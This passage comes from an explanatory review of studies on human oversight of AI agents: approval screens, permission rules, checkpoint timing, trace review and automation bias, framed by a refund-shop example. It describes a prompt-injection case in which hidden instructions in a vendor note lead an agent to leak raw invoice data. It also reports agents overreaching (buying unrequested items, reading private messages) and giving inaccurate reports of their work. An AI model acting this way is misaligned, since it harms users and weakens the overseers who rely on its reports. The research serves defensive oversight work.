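| All three | 566 | 22% | 68% | 9% |

The last row follows from the other three. The paper's text gives 9.4% for leaders and 22.4% for workers, apparently having swapped them.

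Everyone had the right to propose changes, but people without a leading role proposed only about 53 of the 566. None of those are recorded for the ambulance project, although Valentine and colleagues describe a marketer on that project who proposed four changes to its website. He may have been counted as a team lead.

We also can't tell from the number of changes how many were good. Some workers felt that the leaders were changing things when they should have planned more carefully, and people fixing small bugs found little use for the official task list and dealt with the bugs together. There was no comparison group. Valentine and colleagues claim only that crowds organised this way can complete complex work. The three successes support that claim, though researchers were on hand to help with the software.

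### The help that workers arranged for themselves

People find ways to talk to each other even when a platform provides none. *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Ali and colleagues, 2016) studied workers on four crowdsourcing platforms from July 2013 to April 2015. The researchers collected 1,364 surveys in India and the United States, interviewed 118 workers in India, and spent months with some of them at home and among their friends. Two of the platforms, Mechanical Turk and a similar one that Microsoft runs for its own use, had no built-in way for workers to communicate.

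Workers there helped one another by phone, on Facebook, in online forums and in person. Gray and colleagues describe three sorts of help:

- **Administration:** opening an account, avoiding scams and getting paid.
- **Finding work:** recommending tasks that paid well and requesters who could be trusted.
- **Doing the work:** helping with the tasks themselves, and keeping one another company and motivated.

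A friend who helped a newcomer open an account also reassured her that the site wasn't a fraud before she entered her bank details. The researchers had not expected this collaboration. According to Microsoft Research's *Extensive crowdsourcing study reveals surprising results in reversal of platform design assumptions*, measuring it wasn't a goal when the work began, and they learned from interviews that workers shared tasks. A requester looking only at submitted answers would have had no reason to suspect it.

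When a task is designed for one person working alone, workers still talk to each other, but where the requester can't see it. This makes their votes less independent than they look, but it can also improve the work. If the shop's employee asks a colleague how the shop usually handles broken sets, she may make a better decision, but the log will record only that she took four minutes over a case that should have taken 30 seconds. A manager who stopped such delays could be removing the best part of the review.

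Gray and colleagues interviewed Indian workers, many of whom hoped to make a reliable living from the platforms, so casual workers may collaborate less. Workers can also explain a badly designed task to their friends or warn them away from it, but only the requester can redesign it. In *Subcontracting Microwork*, Morris, Bigham and colleagues (2017) proposed that platforms let workers bring in others, either to help with a microtask in real time or to improve the task itself, which would make some of the hidden help official.

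### Authority to reopen an earlier stage

None of these teams included AI agents, and nearly everyone in them was paid to produce something rather than approve it, so the studies don't measure how many more errors a reviewer would stop if she could change the workflow. They do show that a person can find a fault, understand it and still be unable to do anything about it. This can happen whether people or software carry out the earlier stages.

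Suppose the shop now shows its employee every complaint. A customer writes that a lamp arrived cracked. He has ordered two lamps, one for $40 and one for $90, and the second agent looks up the $90 order by mistake. The third agent then proposes a $90 refund. The employee notices that the complaint describes a small desk lamp while the order is for a floor lamp, so she knows something is wrong. But she can't see the other order, so she doesn't know the right amount.

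If she approves the refund, the shop overpays. If she refuses, her refusal goes to the third agent, which still has only the $90 order and may propose the same refund again or drop the case, leaving the customer with nothing. Permission to edit the amount would have solved the broken cup case, but it would not help here because she would have to guess the amount. Her only good option is to send the case back to the second agent with a note about the desk lamp and have every later stage run again on the new result. Without the note, the second agent may well repeat its search and find the same order.

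Without that option, she is in the same position as the programmer with the mock-up that could not be built. Under Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, she has enough epistemic access to detect the error but not enough causal power to correct it.

The 2018 workflow study led to proposals that would suit her. 1cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* suggests a "panic button" for workers who think a task needs redesigning, permission for later workers to inspect a task and return it to an earlier stage, and project managers who watch for these signals. It also recommends telling workers how the workflow is built and the assumptions behind it. The managers may be the most important of these proposals, because a panic button that nobody answers is another of the pseudo-options that Sterz and colleagues warn about.

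Returning a single case also leaves the workflow as it was. If the second agent picks the wrong order whenever a customer has two, the employee will have to return every such case. A flash organization would let her propose a permanent change, such as having the agent ask the customer which order he means, and a manager one level up would accept or reject it. 1cademy's *Supporting Open-Ended Adaptation in Future Crowdsourcing Platforms* describes this as treating the workflow as an editable scaffold. The manager needs time to read proposals and the authority to have a developer carry them out. Few changes came from ordinary workers in the flash organizations, so the manager might also have to ask for proposals.

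Most of the employee's refusals in the earlier example were mistaken. If each one sent the case back to the start and the first agent wrote to the customer again, 98 people would have to answer questions about a refund that was right the first time. The shop could reduce this by asking her to say which stage she thinks is at fault and what it got wrong. A note such as "Wrong lamp, check his other order" takes a few seconds to write, and the software can test it by looking for another order. If there isn't one, the refund can go ahead without contacting the customer.

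## Experiments on approving an agent's actions one at a time

In the lamp case, one agent had found the wrong order, and the customer's complaint revealed the mistake. An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note that contains hidden instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

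The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it. But the file contains something it shouldn't, which the agent put there several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative violation*, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier events. A *local violation* is visible in the action itself, such as sending a file to somebody the user has ruled out. At the shop, a $6,000 refund on a $60 order would be local. If the shop allowed each customer at most $50 in refunds a month, a $30 refund to someone who had received $30 the week before would be cumulative. A reviewer could catch the $6,000 refund from a prompt that showed the exact amount. The $30 refund would be another look-alike, because however much detail the prompt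 gave about it, the reviewer couldn't see the problem unless the prompt also mentioned the earlier refund.

### Four screens for the same decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the screen affects people's decisions to approve or deny an agent's actions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. The cases involved email, shared documents and purchasing, in workflows of up to 12 steps.

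- The *conventional prompt* gave a short description of the action.
- The *exact-action screen* added the precise inputs to the tool.
- The *log* added the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in time order.
- The *consequence screen* contained the same facts as the log, arranged around what the action would bring about.

In the invoice case, the consequence screen quotes the instruction to send only totals. Just above the buttons, it shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events that support this information. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so she has to compare it with the instruction herself.

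The first two screens are closest to what people see at work. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

| Screen | Violations approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
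| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The first column of figures is the unsafe approval rate. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and higher scores mean more demanding work.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The unsafe approval rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, though the median decision took more than twice as long. Organising the information better may have helped further. The log and the consequence screen contained the same facts, but people approved 39 of 120 violations with the log and 29 of 120 with the screen. After adjusting for differences between cases and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the screen lowered the rate by 7.9 points. The 95% interval runs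 from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the screen may have had no benefit. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

A designer would probably still pick the consequence screen of the two, because people decided about five seconds faster with it and found it no more demanding. However, the interval for the time saved barely excludes zero.

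People also refused more legitimate actions as the screens improved. Volunteers with better screens were readier to refuse in general, but they were also better at telling violations from legitimate actions. Using each group's pooled answers, sensitivity (*d′*) is about 1.3 for the conventional prompt, 1.6 for the log and 1.8 for the consequence screen. Response bias (*c*) falls from 0.75 to 0.35 and then 0.19, where lower values mean people were readier to refuse. These figures are rough because pooling hides differences between people.

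### Violations that pass through several steps

The consequence screen did not help with violations that involved a dependency across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 with it and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed for these cases. Suppose the agent had copied the invoice rows into a working file, merged that file into a spreadsheet, and made report.csv from the spreadsheet. A statement that mentioned only the spreadsheet would be accurate but unhelpful, and one that described every step would start to resemble the log. They suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead.

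The tie is also weak evidence because people using the log approved 23% of these violations, compared with 32.5% of violations overall, which left the consequence screen less room for improvement. With only 30 decisions per screen, either screen's figure could be due to chance. In the 12-step workflows, which have the longest logs, people approved 13 of 60 violations with the consequence screen and 20 of 60 with the log.

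The statements in the experiment were also assumed to be correct, whereas in a real product software would have to work them out. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do this. It records what the agent does, ignoring the agent's description, and keeps a list of the sources behind every file. If the agent reads three files and then writes a fourth, the fourth inherits the sources of all three, even if the agent copied nothing from two of them. This makes the monitor less likely to lose track of sensitive data.

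In a test without human reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7, and marked the other 6 as having too little evidence to judge. It raised false alarms on 5 of 120 legitimate actions. When the researchers removed its record of which files came from which, it caught 48 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. When they removed its memory of earlier steps, it caught 16.

The researchers then let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. Two agents had carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs containing an attack, and the monitor reduced these counts to 6 and 7. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The volunteers judged different cases, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the monitor did well enough to raise the question of why a person should be asked at all. Hossain and colleagues argue that software should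 block what it can identify and send people the cases where it lacks evidence. Reviewers would then get the hardest cases with incomplete information, and the experiment doesn't show how well they would judge them.

It also doesn't show what happens when the statement is wrong. Hossain and colleagues call for a study in which some summaries are deliberately false. Reviewers seem likely to miss some of these, judging by the physicians who abandoned their first answers on the advice of a failing AI.

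### A day with an agent that does too much

Reviewers can also approve actions they never requested, even when the approval prompt describes those actions clearly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied *overreach*, meaning actions that go beyond what the user asked for. In August 2026, Yan had 113 people in the United States who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant for a day. It sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and completed their travel plans. The day's goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass.

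Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- Under *per-action approval*, participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Under *automated review*, a language model had decided beforehand which actions clearly fitted the request. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- Under *rules set in advance*, participants chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

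| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Most required actions went through under all three arrangements. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them. They also gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 points less overreach than per-action approval (95% interval, 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant under a stricter correction for multiple comparisons.

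Yan recruited some of the rules group's participants later, without random assignment, because the group had too few. Among participants recruited before that, the gap between the rules group and per-action approval was larger, at 25.0 points.

The automated reviewer referred every case of overreach to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If it had instead refused every action it was unsure about, no overreach would have gone through, but neither would three actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport.

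### Why the rules gave less protection

The 35 participants in this group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "allow" for 10 and "never" for 16. They faced 245 cases of overreach in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

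Choosing "ask" so often should have made the rules about as protective as per-action approval. Suppose participants had approved each kind of action they were asked about as often as the per-action group did. About 81 of the 199 would have gone through, and with the 15 that ran automatically, the total would have been 96 of 245, or 39%. The per-action group let through 40%. The rules did worse because people approved more when the prompts came, and they did so for all seven actions:

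| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Rules set in advance, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
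| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Part of this could be selection, if the most cautious people chose "never" and left more easygoing people to answer the prompts. But even if every action that didn't produce a prompt counts as a refusal, the group approved 133 of 245, or 54%, still well above 40%. Yan's experiment can't show what caused the rest. People who had just written rules may have felt that the important limits were already in place and treated the remaining prompts as routine.

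The popularity of "ask" is easier to understand, because the spending category included both the $35 ride that participants needed and the $25 lounge pass that they hadn't requested. A "never" rule would have stopped the ride, while "allow" would have let the agent buy the pass. Before the simulated day, participants had said what they would want in two examples from each category. They gave different answers in 66 of the 140 pairs, and 53 of those pairs led to an "ask" rule.

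Coarse categories are only part of the explanation. Every private-data action in the experiment was overreach, so participants would have lost nothing by choosing "never", yet 23 of 35 chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They didn't know what the assistant would propose, so it was reasonable to keep their options open. But a person who picks "ask" because it sounds cautious still has to decide later. Yan recommends showing people, before they choose, which actions they would be asked to approve and roughly how often.

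Even firm rules depend on software that sorts actions into the right categories. Yan assigned the categories by hand for the experiment and tested separately whether a language model could assign them from the descriptions of real tools. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the model let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Referring doubtful cases to the user lowered the share wrongly let through to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

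### What it means to approve 40% of overreach

Per-action approval blocked the most overreach, but participants still approved 40.3% of it. They had seen the day's goals, and every prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. So a lack of information, which causes the reviewer's mistake in the invoice case, can't explain this result.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan defined overreach as going beyond the assigned task, but a person may be glad to have an assistant call the airport without being told to. Excluding that call lowers the per-action figure to 32%. Sending an auditor forbidden data is harder to defend, so the 40.3% figure isn't comparable with the unsafe approval rates in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

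But 12 of the 34 people in the per-action group also let the assistant read private messages unrelated to its instructions. Participants in the rules group approved 24 of the 56 prompts they received about actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They may have changed their minds when they saw the particular case, or they may have clicked through without considering it. The money and messages were imaginary, so participants had little reason to refuse.

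A company could not have discovered the difference between the arrangements by asking its users, because participants reported high control under all three and none of their ratings differed reliably between the rules and the other two.

### Making a rule from a real case

People may find it easier to write a useful rule when they have a concrete example. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents a system called ConLeash that builds rules this way. It describes each tool call by where the data comes from, where the result goes, whether the data is sensitive, and what the tool does, such as reading, writing or deleting. ConLeash allows the call if an earlier permission covers it and blocks the call if it breaks a prohibition the user has set. Otherwise it asks the user and offers permissions of different breadth, for example for one file, its folder or the entire disk. The user's choice becomes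 a rule for later calls.

Something similar would have let Yan's participants permit payments to one taxi company without permitting lounge passes. Yan proposes a version for messages, in which the system suggests a rule for a recipient after the user has repeatedly approved messages to that person. Messages to new people would still need approval.

Such rules don't distinguish the raw invoice rows from the totals that the auditor is supposed to receive. ConLeash treats anything made from sensitive data as sensitive, so a rule against sending sensitive files outside the company would block both. If the user instead allowed the agent to send files from that folder, it could send both. Telling them apart requires knowing what the agent did to the data, and a user who wants the auditor to receive only the totals has to say so in terms that the software can check.

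### When to ask

The shop's employee answers one question per refund, just before the money moves. In longer jobs, a designer has to decide how often to interrupt. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat this as a problem of saving time. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When an agent made an error, most of them looked at the final result, went back through the history to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

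In one test task, an agent adds items to a shopping cart in eight steps and gets each step right 87.5% of the time. The chance of a run without errors is 0.875⁸, or 34%. Under the model's assumptions, one mistake spoils every step after it, and each step takes 20 seconds to redo. If the agent goes wrong at step 1 and the user checks only at the end, repeating all eight steps takes 160 seconds. A check after step 4 would have left only 80 seconds of work to repeat. If the agent goes wrong at step 8, the extra check saves no work and takes the user a few seconds.

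Zhou and colleagues' model works backwards from the end of the job, compares the expected time for every possible next checkpoint, and picks the quickest. In a five-step example where the first two steps are the least reliable, the user checks after steps 2 and 3, and the last two steps run without a check between them.

In a test of this schedule, 48 people supervised simulated agents with and without the intermediate checks. The checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 participants preferred them. As the shopping example suggests, the gain depended on where the error was. Participants finished about 29% sooner when it came early and 2% sooner when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when it came late.

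The experiment measured time, so it doesn't show whether the schedule would lower the unsafe approval rate. The model assumes that a person who checks a step can tell whether it is right, but participants in the preliminary study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also assumes that the agent can redo whatever went wrong, which isn't true of a message already sent or a refund already paid. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent is.

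The shop could use both ideas by keeping the check before payment and adding one after the second agent looks up the order. An employee could then catch the wrong lamp before the third agent works out a refund for it.

People's preferences also give some guidance about which actions need a check. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The students most wanted the agent to ask before emailing a professor, rating this 4.65 out of 5. They were less insistent about the task with the highest stakes, choosing the right version of a graded assignment to submit. Pochampally and colleagues think this is because an email can't be recalled and somebody else sees it, whereas a student can check the agent's choice of file. The study had only one task of each kind, so something else about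 emailing a professor could explain the difference.

People who want to be asked also don't always use the question well. Yan's participants chose "ask" and then approved two thirds of the overreach. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when 48 people supervised agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success at stopping such actions once they appeared did not improve as much. Participants intervened more readily when they could tell that a moment called for judgment, so a prompt that looks like every other prompt may be a poor way to get people to intervene.

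### When bad actions are rare

Half of the proposals in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were violations, and 39% of the actions in Yan's were overreach. At the shop, only 2% of proposed refunds are wrong. Applying the volunteers' rates and median times to 1,000 of the shop's refunds gives a rough idea of what a better screen would be worth:

| Screen | Wrong refunds stopped, of 20 | Good refunds refused, of 980 | Hours of review |
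|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 9 | 82 | 4.5 |
| Log | 13 or 14 | 122 or 123 | 10.7 |
| Consequence screen | 15 | 139 | 9.2 |

The consequence screen would stop about 6 more wrong refunds than the conventional prompt, but it would also lead to 57 more wrong refusals and take nearly five more hours. The extra refusals are barely noticeable when half the proposals are bad, so the drawbacks of the better screens seem smaller than they would be in a shop.

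The rates would probably change too. When targets became rare in the search experiments, people wanted more evidence before reporting one. If reviewers of agents react the same way, they will refuse fewer good refunds and fewer wrong ones than the table suggests. Neither experiment varied the share of bad actions, and Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies do so.

The choice of participants could skew the results in either direction. Unpaid volunteers who have agreed to spend 20 minutes judging an agent may be more attentive than an employee late in her shift. But they also don't know the business, have no customers to lose, and won't have to explain their mistakes at work. Yan's participants were paid $10 and took about 11 minutes on average, which is long enough to show how people answer unfamiliar prompts but too short for them to form the habits that matter in daily use.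 *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers approved more of the code that agents wrote as they gained experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that most developers who reviewed code carefully still often approved some of their agents' actions with little scrutiny.

The comparisons between screens should carry over to real work better than the percentages, because all the volunteers worked under the same artificial conditions. But the comparisons still depend on people reading the screens. The log and the consequence screen took at least twice as long as the conventional prompt, and an employee who stops reading the extra lines after the first hundred refunds will lose most of their benefit.

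## Experiments on checking work a machine has already done

The shop's accountant sees refunds only after the shop has paid them. But the accountant can read the agents' complete trace (the record of what they planned, did and found) and repeat any step that looks doubtful. Someone who sees this much should catch errors that an approval prompt doesn't show, if checking isn't too much trouble. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations of an AI's answer reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

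### Errors in a long trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an agent that browses the web. The agent ran in Magentic-UI, an interface that lets users edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and approve irreversible actions. The agent's trace lists every action, with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

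In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people might if they had other things to do while an agent worked. The table excludes attempts that timed out or had technical faults.

| Task | Attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

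Participants could step in at any time, so these are failures of the person and the agent together. The scoring was also generous. Only one of the ten tuna lists was fully correct, but the researchers did not count three others as wrong, since they were incomplete but reasonable.

The aquarium task concerned two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old who would visit four times in a year. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the one failed pizza attempt, the participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

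Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if the answer seemed odd. This is a sensible way to save time, but it can miss errors that don't look odd, such as a total based on a guessed ticket price. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Three shorter versions

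The researchers then designed three ways to summarise a trace. They prepared the summaries by hand, so the study tested the designs but not whether a program could produce the summaries.

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes in order.
- The *citation* version justified the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The *specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one that the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum pass did not want to bring guests.

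Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged three finished answers with each design. Two of the three were wrong. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
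| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

People did best with the specification, but each design had its own questions, and some may have been harder than others. People using the specification also took longest and went back to the full trace most often, so they may have found more errors only because they checked more carefully.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. "The steps it followed from the plan seem logical," one wrote. In the aquarium task, the agent could sensibly plan to look up the price of the passes, look up the ticket prices, multiply the ticket prices by four visits and subtract. But if it guessed one of the ticket prices, a box labelled "look up ticket prices" would not reveal the error. A sensible plan shows that the agent understood the question, but not that each step worked. If an agent's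 plans are nearly always sensible, they don't help reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones.

Looking at the process did help people notice missing steps. One participant saw that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, which the question required. When the specification took the process away, some people felt lost, and one said the context was "very torn apart".

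### More confidence, and the same number of misses

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the actions and screenshots that supported it. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the standard trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong.

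The paper reports the results as *effect sizes*, which are differences between two averages divided by how much individual results typically vary. People who correctly spotted an error took an average of 271 seconds with the standard trace and 230 with the new interface. Individual times typically varied by about 62 seconds around these averages. The 41-second difference is about two thirds of that spread, and a small correction for sample size gives an effect size of −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

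| | Standard trace | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when an error was found | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when an error was missed, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The interval for the time saved includes zero, so the new interface may not have made people faster. The average saving over all answers, including wrong ones, was only 12 seconds.

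The small gain in accuracy came from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers. The paper's averages imply that they found 13 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the standard trace or the new interface. The unsafe approval rate was therefore 46% either way, but participants who missed an error were more confident that nothing was wrong when they used the new interface. The researchers did not test whether this confidence leads to worse decisions, though a reviewer who feels sure has less reason to check again.

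The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, that requirement got a green tick. Hossain and colleagues had called for a study of false summaries, and this experiment comes close to one. But it had no version in which the ticks were always accurate, so it can't show how much harm the false ones did.

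Participants also tended to check things that had a clear answer, such as arithmetic or whether the text matched the screenshot, and missed errors elsewhere. They had no good way to check whether the agent had searched thoroughly. One said it was possible to verify particular facts but not that the search was complete. Ought's judges had similar trouble noticing that evidence was missing.

These estimates are rough because they come from only 12 people. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. A better agent would make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder to notice. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life, so the 46% could be optimistic.

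### Checking after a robot

A person may also check less carefully because the work has been checked already. *Social loafing* is the psychological term for putting less effort into a task as part of a team than alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for it in quality control by having 42 students search pictures of 320 circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that the students moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record where each student looked.

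Some of the students worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot called Panda had supposedly already marked the defects. Panda's marks were correct for the first 240 boards. In the last 80, it missed 5 of the 24 defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those 5, while those working after Panda found 3.30.

The two groups were the same on every measure of effort. Both uncovered about 90% of each picture and spent a similar time on it, which fell from about 19 seconds to 11 as they gained practice. Both said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the result. Cymek and colleagues conclude that people in the team may have moved the square over a defect without noticing it. If so, a manager couldn't detect the problem from how long a reviewer spends on each case or whether she opens every document.

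The evidence is weaker than the paper's significance level of .029 suggests. That figure fits a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test would give a value just above .05. The paper also mistakenly says that people working alone found 80% of all defects, or "19.27 out of 96", which is 20%. The 19.27 makes sense as an average per block of 80 boards, since each block had 24 defects.

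The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result, without any social loafing. By the time Panda made its first mistake, the students who worked after it had searched 240 boards without finding an unmarked defect, while those working alone had come across a defect on about one board in four. The baggage and mammogram experiments found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, so the same result could have occurred even if the students had never thought of Panda as a partner. Either cause would have the same effect on a workflow, but seeded errors should help if the cause is rarity, and making each person's contribution identifiable should help if it is loafing.

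There is also some evidence from pairs of people. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two people checked chemical products one after the other. When the first made almost no mistakes, the second gradually checked less often and missed more of the remaining errors than people who worked alone. The effect seems to depend on how good the first checker is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier research found no drop in effort when a partner was moderately reliable, and that a poor partner can make people try harder. In the refund line, an accountant who trusts the employee might therefore catch fewer of the employee's mistakes than one who doesn't.

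### Overriding biased recommendations

The students assumed too readily that Panda had found everything. Automation bias can also lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of drug prescribing in which errors rose by 57% when a support system wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable. In a much larger experiment, people rejected a machine's advice, but doing so protected no one.

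*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a small loan to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more when the people they chose had done better.

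Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The remaining 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told participants which AI's recommendations they would see, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

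Participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, when tossing a coin would have produced 50%. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. They would also have earned more by following either:

| | Repaid per 100 points lent | Sums done by the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals deciding alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
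| The generic AI's recommendations | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| The fair AI's recommendations | 114.9 | 61.2 |

In their 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues call this tendency to reject a machine's advice "algorithm aversion" and contrast it with automation bias. A reviewer who approves fair and biased advice equally often does little to prevent discrimination, even if they override 45% of the strongest recommendations.

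The recommendations had only a weak influence, but they still passed on some of the bias. Participants with the generic AI were less likely to choose Italians. The findings on gender are less clear. Without AI, participants tended to favour women. According to the report's summary, the generic AI turned this into a bias against women, but according to its detailed results, the AI only reduced the disadvantage of men. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

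The participants' opinions did little to explain their decisions. They rated the two AIs as equally fair, despite having been told about the difference, and those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. The thirteen who later gave interviews generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also complained that nobody had told them whether their decisions had turned out well.

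The task was unusually hard for a person. Professionals who decided alone did no better than chance, so they evidently could infer little about how well applicants could add from their age, income and interview score. A recruiter who knows what predicts success in a job might override more selectively.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

When people see a machine's answer first, they may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. A popular remedy is to have them give their own answer first. Agudo and colleagues tested this with a simulation of RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment before confirming or changing it, and they disagree with it just 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures would be less alarming if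 most of the assessments they confirmed were of low-risk prisoners.

In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged whether three defendants were guilty. About half saw an AI's assessment first, and the others gave their own judgment first. The researchers invented the AI's assessments, making them right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. Across the two experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when it came before the person's own judgment.

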